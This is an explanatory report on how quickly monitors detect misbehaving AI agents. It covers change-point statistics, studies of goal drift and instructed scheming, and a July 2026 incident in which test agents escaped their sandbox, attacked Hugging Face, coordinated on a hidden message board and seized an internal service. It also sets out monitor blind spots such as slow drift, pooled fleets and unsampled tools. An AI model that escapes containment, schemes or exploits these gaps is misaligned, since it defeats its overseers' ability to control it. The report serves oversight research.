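Most published delays cover only the changes the monitor caught. If a monitor catches one of ten changes after two steps and misses the rest, its average delay is still two steps. Frequent false alarms can also make a monitor look fast. *Who Drifted* (2026) compared alarms for drift in an AI judge, a model that scores other models' answers. One alarm repeated a conventional test after every observation without allowing for the repetition. This alarm went off in 67% to 75% of streams in which nothing had changed, and on one dataset 16 of its 60 "detections" came before the change. An e-process that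 used the same observations raised false alarms in 3% of streams and caught 83% to 100% of the changes.

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reports that its system caught 86.8% of shifts in the text that safety classifiers receive, with false-alarm rates of 2% to 10%. Detection took about 40 to 46 steps on average, and 94 steps for the slowest combination of classifier and shift. These shifts were in the classifiers' input, and no model's goal had changed.

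### Hallucinations: 1.3 tokens in theory, 11 or more in practice

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* makes the most direct comparison of theory with practice. It tested monitors on RAGTruth, a collection of AI-written texts in which people had marked the made-up passages. Of the 2,700 test texts, 943 contained at least one such passage. The monitors used 33 features of each token, such as the probability that the model had given it, and had to raise an alarm once the first made-up passage began. The study set every monitor's threshold to produce an average of one false alarm per 100 faithful tokens.

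At that false-alarm rate, Lorden's bound gives a minimum average delay of about 1.3 tokens. The real monitors were much slower:

| Monitor | Average delay among onsets caught | Onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear score for each token | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Nonlinear score for each token | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Recurrent network, alarm on a high score | 13.4 tokens | 30% |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

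A recurrent network reads the tokens in order and carries a memory from one to the next. Its two versions were the fastest, at 11 to 13 tokens, but they caught fewer than a third of the onsets. The study also calculated a delay that includes missed onsets, counting each as if it were detected at the end of the text. That delay was 56 to 66 tokens, more than 40 times the theoretical minimum. Even this is an underestimate, because the missed onsets were never detected.

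Some of the misses come from the design of the test. Each monitor gets only one alarm per text, and an alarm before the onset counts as a miss. The texts have about 120 tokens, so a monitor that raises a false alarm every 100 tokens will often use up its alarm before the onset. This probably explains why the recurrent network with CUSUM caught 32% of onsets at one false alarm per 200 tokens but only 19% at one per 50, even though it took longer to react at the lower rate (13.3 tokens instead of 9.0).

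The made-up passages were also short, averaging 11 tokens, whereas Lorden's bound assumes that a change lasts until the monitor detects it. Under the study's model of passage length, 44% last six tokens or fewer, so many end before a monitor has gathered enough evidence. A hidden goal would probably last much longer, so the low detection rate is less discouraging for the purchasing company than it first appears.

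### Why the monitor used so little of the evidence

The study also explains part of the gap with a formula for the information rate of a score. Let Y be the amount that the score adds to an unrestricted running total at each token. Y must be negative on average before the onset and positive afterwards. A learned score can be in any units. To convert it to nats, find the positive number ω for which

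average of e^(ωY) over faithful tokens = 1.

A true log likelihood ratio has ω = 1, because likelihood ratios average 1 when nothing is wrong. The information rate is then

I = ω × (average of Y after the onset),

and when false alarms are rare, the delay is approximately

ln γ / I,

where γ is the false-alarm interval. This is Lorden's formula with I in place of the KL divergence D.

The value of I can't exceed D. Because e^(ωY) averages 1 over faithful tokens, it is a valid likelihood ratio, though perhaps for a different change from the one that occurred. The monitor is in effect testing for that other change, and it wastes more evidence the more the real change differs from it. The purchasing company had this problem when it designed CUSUM for a 3% flag rate and the agent turned out to be blatant.

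For the recurrent network, ω was 0.95 and Y averaged 0.82 after the onset, so its information rate was 0.78 nats per token. The features carried an estimated 3.5 nats per token, so the score used only about 22% of the available evidence. The formula gives a delay of 4.6/0.78 = 5.9 tokens.

The measured delay was 11.5 tokens, about twice what the formula predicts. According to the study, this remaining factor of two comes from correlation between neighbouring scores, which the formula ignores. The standard correction for correlation predicts far too long a delay, 126 tokens, because it assumes a long run of data, while the monitor usually raised its alarm within a stretch of closely related scores. The factor of two also understates the gap, because the formula predicts the average delay over all onsets, while the 11.5 tokens cover only the quarter that the monitor caught.

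Attempts to improve the information rate mostly failed. Multiplying the score by a constant changes nothing, because ω adjusts to compensate. Reshaping the score to match the true frequency of hallucinations raised the rate by only 12%. Adding a signal that carried an estimated 0.83 nats of further evidence did not shorten the delay. The study attributes this to compressing 33 features into one number. The features differ between faithful and made-up text mainly in how widely they vary, and a CUSUM of this kind responds mostly to changes in their average.

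The estimate of 3.5 nats is also uncertain. It comes from a simple statistical model of the features, and a CUSUM built directly on that model performed badly, with a delay of about 41 tokens. A second method gives 2.8 nats, in which case the score used 1/3.6 of the evidence. Many features also overlap from token to token, so the true amount of new evidence per token is probably lower than either estimate, which would make the minimum delay longer than 1.3 tokens.

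Most of the reduction in delay came from scoring individual tokens better, which seems to be the most useful result for other monitors. Replacing the linear score with the recurrent network and CUSUM cut the delay among caught onsets by 19.3 tokens. The better token score accounted for 12.9 of these and CUSUM for 4.5, while the remaining 1.9 were within the noise. A company that wants faster detection should therefore improve what it measures about each order before working on the alarm rule.

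### Agents that change course during a task

Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, applied CUSUM to the steps of 2,823 agent episodes from 25 datasets. Of these episodes, 770 used real tools. The monitor learns only from healthy episodes. At each step it predicts three kinds of measurement: a numerical summary of what the agent wrote, the model's uncertainty about its own words, and details of the action, such as the tool and any error. CUSUM adds up the prediction errors for each kind separately, and the monitor raises an alarm when any of the three totals passes a threshold, which Dubey set so that 5% of healthy episodes would cause a false alarm.

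To test the monitor, Dubey injected faults into episodes at known steps. The detection rates varied widely between types of fault and between datasets:

| Injected fault | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Goal drift | 66% to 86% on four of five datasets |
| Repeating the same steps | 48% to 100% |
| A series of tool errors | 17% to 100% |
| Malformed data | 5% to 50% |
| The wrong document | 0% to 20% |

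In Dubey's example traces, the alarm came one step after the fault. Dubey does not give an average delay for goal drift, so there is no typical speed to report alongside the 66% to 86%.

The monitor accumulates evidence across steps, so it had the largest advantage when the episode continued for a while after the fault. Dubey compared it with a simpler monitor that scores each step without remembering earlier ones. Across 1,002 episodes with injected faults, the detection rate of the monitor with memory was 9 percentage points higher when at most three steps remained after the fault, 14 points higher with four to eight steps, and 40 points higher with nine or more.

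Dubey's monitor did much worse on data from another project because the episodes were short. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentForesight*, assembled about 2,300 trajectories to train a model that checks an agent's work at every step. They marked each failed trajectory at its decisive error, the earliest step at which a correction could have led to success. Dubey's monitor scored a failed trajectory higher than a healthy one about 75% of the time. However, with the threshold set for 5% false alarms, it caught only 4.8% of failures, no better than flagging 5% of episodes at random. In 61% of the failures, the episode ended within three steps of the decisive error. Among the 53 failures with at least nine steps left, the monitor caught 51%.

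### A new model needs a new threshold

Dubey's monitor also stopped working when the agent's underlying model changed. After calibration on Qwen 2.5, it raised false alarms on 75% of healthy episodes from Llama 3.1, although the tasks and tools were the same. Its AUROC was 0.527, barely better than guessing. Recalibrating it on healthy Llama episodes raised the AUROC to 0.885.

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found a similar problem in long dialogues. Its CUSUM rule, developed on GPT-4o-mini, caught 6 of 18 drifting dialogues with Llama 3 70B within 33 turns, and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. Part of the delay was built in, because the rule could not raise an alarm before turn 40 and the first change came at turn 34. A simpler threshold on another measure caught 11 of the 18 with Llama and 16 with Gemma, but it also gave false alarms in 6 of the 12 dialogues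 without drift with Llama and 3 with Gemma.

Recalibration requires healthy episodes from the new model, which is awkward for a company that worries about hidden goals. If the model's goal changed with the update, the monitor would learn the new behaviour as normal unless people checked the orders used for calibration.

### Failures that nobody injected

Dubey also collected 30 episodes without injected faults, using a high sampling temperature to make mistakes more likely. Eleven failed. In seven the agent stopped without finishing, in three it made up a count, and in one it added material its sources did not support. The monitor caught one of the three made-up counts. Its AUROC for the failures was between 0.31 and 0.42, so it tended to score healthy episodes as more suspicious than failed ones. Even after recalibration for the higher temperature, it raised false alarms on 36% of healthy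 episodes.

Eleven failures are too few to estimate a detection rate, and none involved goal drift. Still, they provide no evidence that the success with injected faults extends to natural ones. A five-line check for a missing final answer caught all seven agents that stopped early, with no false alarms. This suggests that for failures someone has anticipated, a specific check may be more useful than a general monitor.

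### Warnings before a violation

A monitor can also be designed to warn of harm before it happens, which makes its delay negative. In *SAFETYDRIFT*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) built a monitor for agents that leak data through a series of individually reasonable steps. An agent might read customer records, save them to a file, and then e-mail a summary to someone outside the company.

The monitor sorts the agent's situation into five levels, from safe to violated, according to the most sensitive data it has seen, the most powerful tool it has used and whether its actions can be undone. From past traces, the researchers estimated the probability of moving from each level to each other level in one step. If P is the table of these probabilities, the chance of reaching a violation from level i within h steps is

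the entry of Pʰ in row i and the "violated" column.

The monitor raises an alarm when the chance of a violation gets too high. In communication tasks, an agent at the second-lowest level had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps. In system administration and debugging tasks, the chance was below 5% from every level.

The researchers ran Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated tasks and kept 72 of the 357 traces for testing. The monitor caught 36 of the 38 violations (94.7%), on average 3.7 steps before they happened. It raised false alarms on 4 of the 34 safe traces (11.8%). A language model that judged each step separately caught 52.6% of the violations and raised false alarms on 38.2% of the safe traces.

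These numbers are less impressive given how much the violation rate varied by type of task. All 100 communication traces ended in a violation, as did 80 of the 100 data-handling traces, but only 6 of the other 157 did. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling trace, without looking at what the agent did, would have caught 180 of the 186 violations (97%) and falsely flagged 20 of the 171 safe traces (12%). The monitor did about as well as this rule, so the test gives little evidence that it can tell dangerous traces from safe ones within the same type of task.

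The labels have a related weakness, because they mostly come from the same rules about tools and files that the monitor uses. If an agent reads sensitive data and then sends an e-mail, that counts as a violation even if the e-mail doesn't include the data. The agents were also doing ordinary tasks carelessly rather than hiding anything, and the monitor could see every tool they used.

### Scheming in completed episodes

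*Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues, 2026) studied behaviour much closer to a hidden goal. The researchers collected 7,500 trajectories from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in five simulated workplaces. In half of them, the agent had a secret side task, such as adding a hidden administrator account while setting up cloud storage. The monitors were language models that read the agent's actions and outputs, but not its reasoning, and rated how suspicious each trajectory was from 1 to 10. The researchers chose the monitors' instructions using only synthetic examples.

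The researchers measured performance over false-positive rates from 0% to 20%, because a monitor with a higher rate would raise more alarms than people could investigate. Their measure, the partial AUROC, is the average detection rate over that range. The monitors they selected with each of their two synthetic datasets scored 0.853 and 0.866, so they caught about 86% of the scheming trajectories on average. Random guessing would score 0.1. More elaborate ways of refining the monitors' instructions brought little or no further improvement.

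These monitors read a trajectory only after it has ended, so the study did not measure a delay. In a deployment, the delay would depend mainly on how often the agent acted on its goal. Suppose a monitor flags 85% of sabotaged episodes and 10% of honest ones. If the agent sabotaged every episode, the SPRT would need a handful of episodes at the error rates used earlier. If it sabotaged one episode in 100, the flag rate would rise only from 10% to 10.75%, and the test would need about 20,800 episodes. People who investigated individual flags could find the sabotage sooner, but about 92% of the flags would be false.

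The 86% figure also applies only to sabotage that worked. Storf and colleagues excluded about 49% of the trajectories with a side task because the agent had not completed it. This was reasonable, since an agent that tried and failed can leave the same final state as one that ignored the instruction. But a deployed agent's failed attempts would also be evidence about its goal, and we can't tell from the study how many of them a monitor would notice.

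### Is an injected fault a fair substitute for a hidden goal?

Experimenters know when an injected fault began, which is much harder to establish for natural errors. *TrajAudit* (2026) tested a tool that searches failed coding episodes for the decisive error. When the tool picked the wrong step, it was too late 81% of the time, with an average delay of 14.5 steps. A flawed plan at the start of an episode leaves no visible turning point, so the tool often picked the step where the consequences appeared. A hidden goal that the agent had from the beginning would probably cause the same difficulty.

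Injected goal drift also seems unusually obvious. Dubey had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge some of the episodes, and it recognised all 21 cases of goal drift, although it caught only 55% of failures overall. If a language model can spot every case by reading the episode, the agent was probably not concealing much. In a separate test, four of five drifting episodes recovered when Dubey's system reran them from an earlier step, whereas an agent with a goal of its own would still have that goal after a restart.

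The injected changes were also abrupt. Dubey acknowledges that slow goal drift escaped every monitor that looked for surprising steps. Each step of a slow drift is easy to predict from the one before, so little surprise accumulates. Other simulations had similar results. In *From Admission to Invariants* (2026), a measure of slow drift took between 336 and 802 steps to reach a fixed alarm level, while a system that checked each action against rules never reacted in 3,000 steps. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) tested monitors that predict what a simulated agent will observe next, and found they could not detect drift that came and went in cycles.

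He, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Suspicious Steps*, compared obvious and less obvious divergence directly, using 248 trajectories they built, which averaged about eight steps. In 80, the agent stayed on the assigned task. In 81, it started on the task and then departed from it, for example by pursuing a related but different objective. In the other 87, every step looked like part of the task, but the agent relied on weak evidence, left something undone or carried on after the task was finished. They scored their monitor with F1, which combines the share of cases caught with the share of alarms that were correct.

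| | Result |
|---|---|
| Clear departures from the task (two larger monitor models) | F1 above 93% on all three sets of tasks |
| Faithful trajectories without an alarm (same models) | At least 95.8% |
| Trajectories that kept looking like the task (all three models) | Median F1 of 18.2%, ranging from 0% to 98.4% |

The best results in the last row came from desktop tasks, where the screen usually showed whether the task was complete. The worst came from tasks that were mostly reading and reasoning, where careful checking and pointless checking look much the same. A purchasing agent that favours one supplier among equally good offers belongs with the harder cases, because no single order shows that the choice was wrong. He and colleagues marked the step where each clear departure began, but counted an alarm at any step as a success and did not report the delay.

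In instructed sabotage, unlike with injected faults, the agent really does pursue a second goal and tries to hide it, but someone has told it what the goal is and when to act. Storf and colleagues also made their side tasks extreme to keep the labels clear. The monitors often succeeded by detecting needlessly complicated code, or comments about making something "subtle". They tended to fail when the agent disclosed a suspicious action and gave it an innocent explanation. A mild preference that a model acquired in training might produce no such clues, but the model might also not try to hide it, which would make a simple count of its choices more reliable.

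The experiments therefore support some general lessons better than specific numbers. Monitors need time after the change, a good score and a reference from the same model, and this should apply equally to hidden goals. The detection rates are probably optimistic, because most tests used changes that were larger, more sudden or more visible than a careful agent's would be.

### The missing experiment

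No published study appears to have measured how long monitors take to detect a hidden goal that an agent holds over many episodes. The closest is *Lightweight Restraints for Powerful Agents* (2026), which spread a three-step sabotage plan over up to three sessions of work on a simulated AI company's code. But each session used a new agent with no memory, and the researchers gave it that session's step of the plan. They counted how many sessions the monitors flagged and did not measure how long the plan went undetected.

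Experiments that give a model a lasting secret tend not to measure how long detection takes. *Even More Deception* (2026) gave language models concealed objectives in the party game Werewolf. The other players were largely unable to identify these models, even after the researchers asked them to watch for players with a different objective. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a 2025 test in which researchers trained a hidden objective into a model and compared eight techniques for auditing it. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) covers a similar exercise in which, according to the title, the audits missed the secret. An audit can show whether investigators find a secret when they look for it, but not how soon routine monitoring would have raised an alarm.

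Outside the laboratory, *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) describes a system that was supposed to recommend useful content but gradually came to favour whatever attracted clicks. People took several weeks to notice, compared with several days to two weeks for two other faults Pandey describes. The systems in this account handled about a billion events a day, so the delay can't have come from a shortage of observations. The usual measures all looked healthy, and the decline appeared only in figures that other teams collected less often, such as how many users came back. The account is one engineer's recollection and gives no detection or false-alarm rates, and the system made no attempt to hide what it was doing.

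The missing experiment could be run with existing technology. Researchers could give a purchasing agent a mild preference for one supplier, switch it on at a random point in a long series of simulated orders, and record when the alarm came, counting every miss. The main obstacle is the amount of data. The theory predicts that detecting the slight change would take 1,900 orders, so 100 runs would require about 190,000 orders after the switch. Confirming that false alarms are 100,000 orders apart would require far more data, since observing 100 false alarms would take about 10 million faithful orders.

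## How long would detection take in a real deployment?

A delay of 1,900 orders could last an afternoon or several years, depending on how quickly orders arrive and how many of them the monitor examines. The delay also doesn't include the time someone needs after the alarm to review it, stop the agent and tell anyone the agent has harmed.

### A hundred copies of one agent

Suppose the company runs 100 copies of the purchasing agent, and each handles 100 orders a day. Together they handle 10,000 orders a day, so one false alarm per 100,000 orders means a false alarm about every ten days.

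A bad model update could make all the copies diverge at once. Every order is then evidence of the same change, so the company can pool the whole fleet's orders into a single CUSUM. If the flag rate rises from 2% to 3%, the fleet handles the 1,900 orders needed for detection in about five hours.

Pooling hides the change if only one copy diverges, perhaps because of something in its saved notes, since the fleet's flag rate rises from 2% to just 2.01%. A pooled CUSUM designed for a 3% rate would keep falling on average until nearly half the copies had diverged. Designing it for a smaller rise doesn't help much. The shift is a hundredth as large as in the single copy, so each order supplies about a ten-thousandth of the evidence, and the fleet has only 100 times as many orders. At the earlier error rates, an SPRT would need about 25 million orders to tell 2.01% from 2%, which is nearly seven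 years of the fleet's work.

The company should therefore keep a separate CUSUM for each copy as well. A copy handles 100 orders a day, so detecting the slight change takes about 19 days. The thresholds don't need to be higher than the pooled monitor's. Each order counts towards only one copy's total, so if every copy has a false alarm once per 100,000 of its own orders, the fleet still has one per 100,000 orders.

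Running both kinds of monitor adds little to detection time. If each gets half of the false-alarm allowance, detection takes about 22 days instead of 19 for a single copy, and less than an hour longer for the whole fleet.

The five-hour figure is more fragile than the 19-day one because the copies share some of their noise. If a supplier rearranges its catalogue, all 100 copies may make odd purchases on the same day. Suppose the faithful flag rate varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 0.44 percentage points. Any two flags on the same day then have a correlation of about 0.001, and the earlier formula for effective sample size gives

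10,000/(1 + 9,999 × 0.001) ≈ 900

independent orders a day for the whole fleet. Evidence worth 1,900 independent orders now takes about two days to collect. The same correlation barely affects a single copy, whose 100 daily orders are still worth 91. The company can also compare a suspect copy with the other 99 on the same day, which cancels most of the shared noise unless they have diverged too.

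### Orders that nobody examines

If the checker examines a random 5% of orders, it sees 500 a day from the fleet, and the pooled monitor takes about four days instead of five hours. These are the delays when the monitors keep the same thresholds:

| What changes | Every order examined | 5% of orders examined |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 copies, to a 3% flag rate | 5 hours | 4 days |
| All 100 copies, to a 10% flag rate | 13 minutes | 4 hours |
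| One copy, to a 3% flag rate | 19 days | 13 months |
| One copy, to a 10% flag rate | 1 day | 18 days |

The company can recover some of the lost time by lowering the alarm threshold. With 5% coverage, the pooled monitor checks fewer orders, so it raises a false alarm only about every 200 days. If the company lowers the threshold until false alarms are ten days apart again, the four-day delay falls to about a day and a half.

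Low coverage does more damage when the harm comes from a single act. If the agent makes one unauthorised payment and the company examines 5% of orders, it has at most a 5% chance of seeing the payment, however long it waits. With coverage c and k such payments, the chance of examining at least one is

1 − (1 − c)ᵏ.

At 5% coverage, the agent would have to make 59 unauthorised payments before the monitor had a 95% chance of examining at least one. At 99.9% coverage, one payment is enough. The monitor must also recognise the payment as unauthorised. If it fails to recognise a tenth of the unauthorised payments it examines, even complete coverage gives only a 90% chance of detecting a single payment.

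A company with a limited budget can choose which orders to examine. If 1% of orders involve a payment to a new account, it could examine all of those and a random 4% of the rest, which takes about as much effort as examining a random 5% of all orders. This raises the chance of examining the unauthorised payment from 5% to 100%. The pooled monitor would take about five days instead of four to detect the slight change, counting only the random sample.

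The formula assumes that the unexamined orders are a random selection. In practice, the monitor is more likely to miss a whole type of work, such as everything done through a tool that nobody has connected to it. If an agent misbehaves only there, the monitor will never detect it, even if coverage is 99% overall. The company should choose its sample after the agent has acted, so that the agent can't behave well only on the sampled orders.

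### How many alarms can people read?

A CUSUM that raises a false alarm every ten days creates very little work. Monitors that judge individual episodes can create far more, especially if the false-alarm rate applies to each step. Suppose an order takes 20 steps and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of steps. If the errors are independent, it flags

1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18%

of faithful orders. To flag only 1% of orders, the monitor would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.05% per step. In practice errors may cluster in a few unusual orders, in which case fewer than 18% would have a flag.

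Researchers often allow monitors a fairly high false-alarm rate. In METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), for example, the AI evaluation nonprofit set its monitor to flag 5% of innocent runs. That is reasonable for comparing monitors, but at 10 minutes per review it would be expensive for the purchasing fleet:

| False-alarm rate | Faithful orders flagged per day | Full-time reviewers needed |
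|---|---|---|
| 1% per step | 1,820 | 38 |
| 5% per order | 500 | 10 |
| 1% per order | 100 | 2 |

If the company hires too few reviewers, the review lag can grow longer than the detection delay. With 500 alarms a day and enough staff to review 400, the backlog grows by 100 a day. After a month it holds 3,000 alarms, and a new one waits more than a week unless somebody moves it up the queue.

Most of the alarms will also be false if misbehaviour is rare. Let s be the share of orders that the agent sabotages, d the share of sabotaged orders that the monitor flags, and f the share of faithful orders that it flags. The share of flags that are real is then

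sd/(sd + (1 − s)f).

For a monitor that flags 85% of sabotaged orders, this gives:

| Orders sabotaged | Real share of flags when f is 5% | Real share of flags when f is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.17% | 7.8% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0017% | 0.085% |

In the middle row, the fleet commits about one act of sabotage a day. With a 5% false-alarm rate, reviewers have to find it among 500 false alarms. The right-hand column is optimistic because a stricter threshold would usually make the monitor miss more sabotage.

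Base rates matter for the CUSUM as well. If one copy diverges each year, the separate monitors will raise about 37 false alarms for every real one, so fewer than 3% of alarms are real. Making false alarms ten times rarer increases the share of real alarms to about a fifth, but the delay for the slight change grows from 19 days to 30. A company whose managers have begun to ignore the alarms might prefer the slower monitor.

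### What developers report

Four lags make up the time between an agent's first misbehaviour and public knowledge of it. The detection lag lasts until a monitor raises an alarm, the review lag until somebody understands what the alarm means, the response lag until somebody stops the activity, and the disclosure lag until the affected people or the public find out. Review and response can overlap, because a company can stop an agent before fully understanding what went wrong.

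In March 2026, OpenAI reported that it was monitoring more than 99.9% of its internal coding traffic and sending severe cases for human review within 30 minutes. The monitor was a language model that read everything the agent saw and did, including its reasoning. The 30 minutes is only part of the review lag, and doesn't include how long an agent misbehaves before the monitor detects it or how long the human takes to decide.

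By October the system had several layers, according to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). It starts with probes that read a model's activations, followed by a model that reviews the agent's work, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response. The order suggests that checks using few resources decide which cases get checks that use more. This would reduce the review load, but a case that an early layer wrongly dismisses may never reach a person. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current traffic, and has people try to defeat it.

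The 99.9% figure covered only coding traffic. Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, studied the system as it stood on 21 July. Constantin's *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (2026) reports their estimates of how much traffic was eligible for monitoring: 99.2% for internal Codex coding agents, but only between 75% and 94% for agentic use of the company's strongest models overall. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) adds that the uncertainty was substantial in both directions. Eligible traffic is supposed to reach a monitor, but errors and bugs can prevent this.

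### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, shows how different the lags can be. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. Some of the agents escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face to look for solutions to the tests. OpenAI's technical report gives most of the times, in UTC.

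| Lag | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection by Hugging Face | 11 July, 04:38: agents extract internal settings from one of its servers | 13 to 16 July | About 2 to 5 days |
| Detection by OpenAI | 11 July, 04:38 | 19 July, 12:03: alert about other activity | 8 days 7 hours |
| Response by OpenAI | 19 July, 12:03 | 19 July, 17:37: staff begin to stop the test runs | 5 hours 34 minutes |
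| Review by OpenAI | 19 July, 12:03 | 20 July: staff connect the activity to Hugging Face | 12 to 36 hours |
| Disclosure to Hugging Face | 20 July | 20 July | Same day |
| Disclosure to the public by OpenAI | 20 July | 21 July | 1 day |

Hugging Face's own detection time is uncertain. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, dates the detection to "earlier this week", after the intruder had moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. An AI system that sorts security signals had flagged the intrusion. Hugging Face then changed its alerts so that a serious signal would page somebody within minutes on any day. A warning may therefore have waited over the weekend, which would make part of the two to five days review lag, but the disclosure doesn't settle this.

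The eight-day figure makes OpenAI's monitoring look better than it was, because the attack on Hugging Face did not cause the alert. On 19 July, a cybersecurity tool flagged unusual requests involving access rights while agents were attacking OpenAI's own research systems. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after its break-in. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the break-in had affected its data. Without the separate activity on 19 July, the link might have taken longer to find.

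OpenAI had also received earlier warnings. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a security tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Staff traced the activity to the same kind of test and found that agents were using the message board, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after agents had overloaded an internal software service, responders found that the agents had taken control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed several weaknesses and resumed the tests on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again the next day.

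The June alert came a day after agents first took control of the service, so detection was not the main problem at that stage. The review did not lead to a lasting response, and in early July the leaders of incident response still didn't know about the message board or its significance. A more sensitive monitor would have helped little if its alarm had gone to the same people under the same procedures.

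The delay in responding mattered too, because the agents worked fast. At Hugging Face, they went from running code on one server to having administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours. At OpenAI, five and a half hours passed between the alert on 19 July and the first attempts to stop the tests. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets and gained full control of an underlying machine.

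OpenAI's monitoring of agents' reasoning had concentrated on internal coding, but the incident happened in research workloads. Gaps like this make an overall coverage figure misleading. According to OpenAI, the monitoring it has since deployed would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, because the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI improved its detection of this kind of behaviour with hindsight, and it did not give a false-alarm rate with the claim.

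OpenAI's new goal is to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging concerning activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. These targets allow about an hour from alarm to pause, compared with five and a half hours on 19 July. The hour is a goal rather than a measured result, and it doesn't include the time before a monitor flags the activity.

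The agents in this incident took thousands of conspicuous actions to pass their tests, rather than hiding a mild preference across thousands of orders. Cutting the review from a day to 30 minutes could prevent most of the harm when agents can take over several clusters in 13 hours, but it saves only about 5% of the total time when a slow favouritism takes 19 days to detect.

### What outsiders would need to know

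Published figures don't yet show how quickly developers' monitors work. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a study from the 2026 winter fellowship at the research organisation GovAI, covers monitoring in which monitors and reviewers look at actions after the agent has carried them out. It concludes that outsiders cannot tell how effective monitoring is overall at OpenAI or Anthropic from what the companies publish. It found no other developer that had published anything about such monitoring.

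Both companies test their monitors with synthetic attacks, transcripts written to contain harmful actions a misaligned model might take. According to GovAI, Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but later filters can discard a flagged transcript before a person sees it. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags everything employees have flagged independently, but this is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious cases.

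The first of these gaps could be large, because the detection rates of successive stages multiply. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of attacks, a second model passes on 80% of those, and human reviewers recognise 70% of what they receive. The whole pipeline then catches

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50%

of attacks, although the company could truthfully publish the figure of 90%.

GovAI recommends that companies report coverage for each type of deployment, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the time between an attack and its detection. It also recommends making synthetic attacks realistic, because otherwise the detection rates mean little. Coverage figures for each type of deployment would have been useful before July 2026, when outsiders could learn nothing about research workloads from a figure for coding traffic.

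A company could measure detection lag by planting synthetic attacks in live traffic. It would know when each attack began, and it could also count the attacks that never reached a person. If it plants 100 attacks and all of them reach human review, it can be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that it misses fewer than about 3% of attacks of that kind. To measure the delay for a slowly accumulating preference, it would have to plant a long series of slightly biased orders instead of a single transcript.

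Disclosure can take much longer than it did in the Hugging Face case. On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which describes how the company will track, investigate and disclose misaligned behaviour. It also released six reports on behaviour it had observed in the previous six months. The framework is voluntary, so outsiders still depend on the company to recognise a case and decide to report it.

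Independent investigators can check a developer's account, but they need time and access. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. Their report came out on 26 August, five weeks after OpenAI's public disclosure. It covers events from 26 June to 13 July, so it does not independently check how OpenAI handled the alert on 19 July.

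The volume of evidence was also a problem. Hall and Thompson (2026) report in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million file fragments from the message board. The investigators relied on AI to analyse this evidence, which cost roughly $400,000, or about $300 per transcript. At that price, outside investigators could examine serious incidents but not a company's routine traffic. They also had to worry about whether the AI's account of the other agents was true.

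Apollo Research, which studies scheming, proposes that third parties start checking a model before its release, either by assessing training runs or by verifying developers' safety claims about them. Assessors could look at intermediate versions of the model, records of its behaviour in training, the rewards it received, and how the developer responded to warning signs. Apollo plans to offer these assessments, so it would benefit if they became standard.

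The proposal concerns training and would not measure how fast a deployed monitor reacts, but it could have been relevant to the Hugging Face case. OpenAI later reviewed the main model's training runs and found that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding systems had increased as training went on. An assessor who saw that increase at the time could have warned OpenAI before the July tests began.
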